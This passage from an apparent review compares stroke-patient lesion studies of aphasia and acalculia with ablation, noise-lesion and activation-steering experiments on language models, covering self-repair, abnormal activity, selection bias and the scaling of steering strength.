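The symptoms also combined differently in models and people. In a smaller set that experts scored, 50 of 306 human samples matched a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops. Still, Roll and colleagues rightly conclude that a few model lesions with symptoms like a patient's do not show that models and brains are organized alike.

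### Errors on the same pictures

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, found a closer match with a narrower question. They asked whether damage makes the same pictures hard to name for a model as for patients. They compared 88 patients with LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion parameters that processes both images and text, on the same 175 pictures. Instead of zeroing weights, they multiplied them by random noise, so a weight w became

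w' = w(1 + ε).

The researchers predicted that the model's errors would match people's when they were based on meaning, such as calling a cat a dog, because the model also has to choose among words with related meanings. They didn't expect a match for errors based on sound, such as calling a cat a mat, because the model outputs pieces of text without assembling speech sounds. Across pictures, the rates of correct answers and of several kinds of error, including those based on meaning, were correlated between people and the model, with coefficients from 0.32 to 0.50. Errors based on sound (0.11) and invented words unlike the target (0.08) showed no significant correlation, as predicted.

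Correctly predicting both a match and a mismatch is better evidence than predicting a match alone. But a correlation of 0.50 means that the model's and the patients' results share only a quarter of their variation across pictures, and some of that may be because rare objects are hard for anyone to name. The result is compatible with Roll and colleagues' because a model can do badly on the same pictures as the patients while making a different mix of errors.

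In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to predict the location of patients' brain damage from the errors they made, then used it to predict a brain lesion from the errors of a damaged LLaVA. They compared the predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's. The match was better than chance in 67% of the conditions for picture naming and 68.3% of those for sentence completion.

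This is weaker support for a shared organization than it seems, because the same error profile determined both the predicted lesion and the choice of patients for comparison. If errors predict lesions in people, anything that makes errors similar enough to a patient's should often pass this test, whatever its mechanism. Fridriksson and colleagues accept that the match does not show the mechanisms are the same.

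### Self-repair after ablation

Another difficulty is that a component can matter in the intact model even if removing it changes little. Later layers may respond to its absence by contributing more than usual, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Suppose that an attention head directly adds 3 points to the score of 56 as the answer to 7 × 8. If the score falls by only 1 point when researchers ablate the head, later layers have made up the other 2. In general,

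repair = D − T,

where D is the component's direct contribution to the score and T is the total fall after its removal.

Self-repair makes it harder to interpret a spared ability. If an ablation leaves number comparison intact, comparison may never have depended on the missing component, or later layers may have compensated with information from other components. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring the later layers' output before and after the ablation. They can also prevent compensation by freezing those layers at their values from the intact model, then test whether comparison fails.

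Lesions tend to have less effect in larger models. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms of aphasia after they ablated a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, but symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers at once. This could be self-repair, or the layers may do overlapping work, so that losing one makes little difference even if the others do not adjust. The filters on GPT-2 XL did little harm to addition when applied to one type of module but much more when applied to both, and this result could have either explanation.

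Patients also compensate, but usually in a different way, because their brains can change after the injury. WT, for example, practiced multiplication for four weeks. An ablated model's weights stay fixed, so any compensation has to come from existing mechanisms and takes effect as soon as the model processes the next problem. This rules out one concern with patients, that the damaged system has learned something new since the injury.

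### Activity unlike anything in training

Zeroing a component can do more than remove information. Suppose an MLP neuron's activity always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers use the small differences to determine a number's size. Setting the neuron to 0 erases those differences, but it also moves the activity by about 10, five times the width of the normal range. Later layers have never received such a signal and may respond unpredictably. If the model then fails to compare numbers, the cause may be this abnormal signal rather than the loss of information about size.

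Mean ablation would set this neuron to 10 and remove the differences without the large shift. In a related check, Roll and colleagues replaced weights with their average instead of zero and found similar symptoms, so their results do not seem to depend on using zero. However, average weights can also produce activity that never occurs in the intact model.

Kisako and colleagues patched in activity from a real input, which keeps each piece realistic, but the combination may still be unusual. In Llama, the verb agreement circuit had a faithfulness of 1.60 on its own task, meaning that the model favored the right verb more strongly than it did when intact. Components outside the circuit may normally weaken that preference, or mixing activity from two sentences may have exaggerated it.

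An ablation that creates unfamiliar activity breaks the counterpart of the neuropsychologists' assumption that damage only takes components away.

### Testing a lesion on new problems

When researchers search thousands of components for the most selective ones, the highest scores will be partly due to chance. If 10,000 neurons had no real preference for numbers and their scores varied by chance around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would typically be almost 4. That neuron's expected score on new data would still be 0.

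Wu and colleagues found a large drop of this kind when they looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts, such as a city or a person. They measured selectivity by how much the responses to a concept differed from the other responses. In one representative model, selectivity was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons but only about 2 on new data. Some of the selectivity was real, but for several concepts it was lower than for meaningless concepts.

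Lesions also have to be tested on prompts that were not used to select them. A search selected the attention heads for the aphasia lesions because ablating them changed one Cinderella story, and the lesions failed the test on other prompts. For arithmetic, researchers could choose neurons using half of the multiplication table and measure the damage on the other half. Since 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 have the same answer, both should go in the same half.

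### Scaling a steering vector

Steering requires a choice of strength, and the same vector can be a large disturbance in one model and a small one in another. If the residual-stream vector has a length of 50 in one model and 200 in another, adding a vector of length 10 amounts to 20% of the activity in the first and 5% in the second. Wu and colleagues therefore set

h' = h + c‖h‖d,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activity, d is a direction of length 1 and c is the chosen fraction.

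The researchers demonstrated the problem by steering five Qwen3 models toward concepts such as Paris. When they left the steering vectors in their original units, the push ranged from 12 to 27% of the length of the model's activity vector, with no regular relation to model size. Larger models nevertheless seemed easier to steer. This trend was no longer significant when the researchers corrected the units, the effect measure, or the use of one fixed layer and strength. With all the corrections, the estimated effect still rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.73, so the data are consistent with either no trend or a moderate one.

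As steering got stronger, its effect on the intended concept rose at first and then fell, because steering too strongly degraded the model's output in general. A researcher who steered a magnitude direction at a single strength could therefore miss its effect on comparison or impair arithmetic as well. Testing both tasks at several strengths would show whether any range of strengths changes only comparison.

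Wu and colleagues also required each direction to be specific. The Paris direction had to make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. The aphasia study shows why random directions are needed. It tried to undo its lesions by deleting the matching aphasia direction, and the output stopped resembling that type of aphasia in 53 of 54 cases. Deleting a random direction had the same effect in 50 or 51. In nearly all of the 53 cases, the output became scrambled text, not normal speech.

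### What researchers can do with a model but not a patient

These faults are easier to correct in a model than in a patient. Nobody tested BOO on the multiplication table before her stroke, but researchers can give a model the same problems before and after ablation. Because they are comparing the model with itself, differences in schooling do not affect the result, and they can see which answers the ablation changed.

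Researchers can also vary the severity of a lesion, as Roll and colleagues did in steps of 25%, which lets them directly test whether two tasks depend on a single resource. Suppose that lesion X at half severity and lesion Y at full severity each reduce accuracy on multiplication facts to 60%, but accuracy on comparison stays at 97% after X and falls to 70% after Y. If both tasks depended only on how much of one resource remained, equal scores on facts would mean that equal amounts remained, and comparison should have suffered equally. To run the same test, a neuropsychologist would need two patients who happened to have the same score on facts.

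Random lesions can test the objection that double dissociations are only the extremes of chance variation. Researchers could remove 1,000 random sets of 28 neurons from the same model and plot the difference in performance between the two tasks after each removal. A targeted lesion would be convincing only if its difference lay far outside the range of the random ones. Nobody can measure that range for brain lesions. Yang and colleagues repeated their damage with 50 sets of random noise, and the pattern of difficulty across pictures was almost identical in the two halves of the data (reliability above 0.998).

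That reliability applies to one model. Fifty lesions of LLaVA are closer to fifty injuries of the same brain than to fifty patients, so they cannot show that other models are organized the same way. Researchers need separately trained models to test that. Roll and colleagues found similar symptoms across the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, which suggests that some effects of damage are not specific to one model.

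Finally, an ablation is reversible. Researchers can restore one or all of the missing heads and test the model again. In the aphasia study, restoring the heads while the model processed the prompt and removing them again while it generated its answer undid 53 of the 54 lesions. The lesions had therefore mainly affected how the model processed the prompt. An examiner cannot run this test on a patient, because it would mean repairing the brain during the question and damaging it again before the answer.

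### Crossing arithmetic facts with comparison

Kisako and colleagues' design could be adapted to test for the contrast between BOO and MAR in a language model. Researchers would replace the original tasks with single-digit multiplication and number comparison, identify a circuit for each, and then disrupt one circuit at a time. Neither Kisako and colleagues nor the teams who studied arithmetic neurons and Qwen's size directions tested both multiplication facts and comparison after the same intervention, though another team may have done so.

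Both tasks should use the same numerals and require a number as the answer. Otherwise, a lesion that affects how the model handles the letters A and B, for example, might look like a loss of comparison. A third task, in which the model only repeats one of the numbers, would test whether it can still read and produce them. If repetition fails too, the lesion resembles a secondary acalculia. Comparison scores also need to be corrected for guessing, as MAR's were.

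The multiplication task may be harder to make equivalent for patients and models, because a model may combine several rules to reach a product that a patient remembers. Researchers could look for this difference in the errors that an ablation causes. If a small ablation makes the model fail at 7 × 8 but not at 7 × 9, the model probably stored the two products separately.
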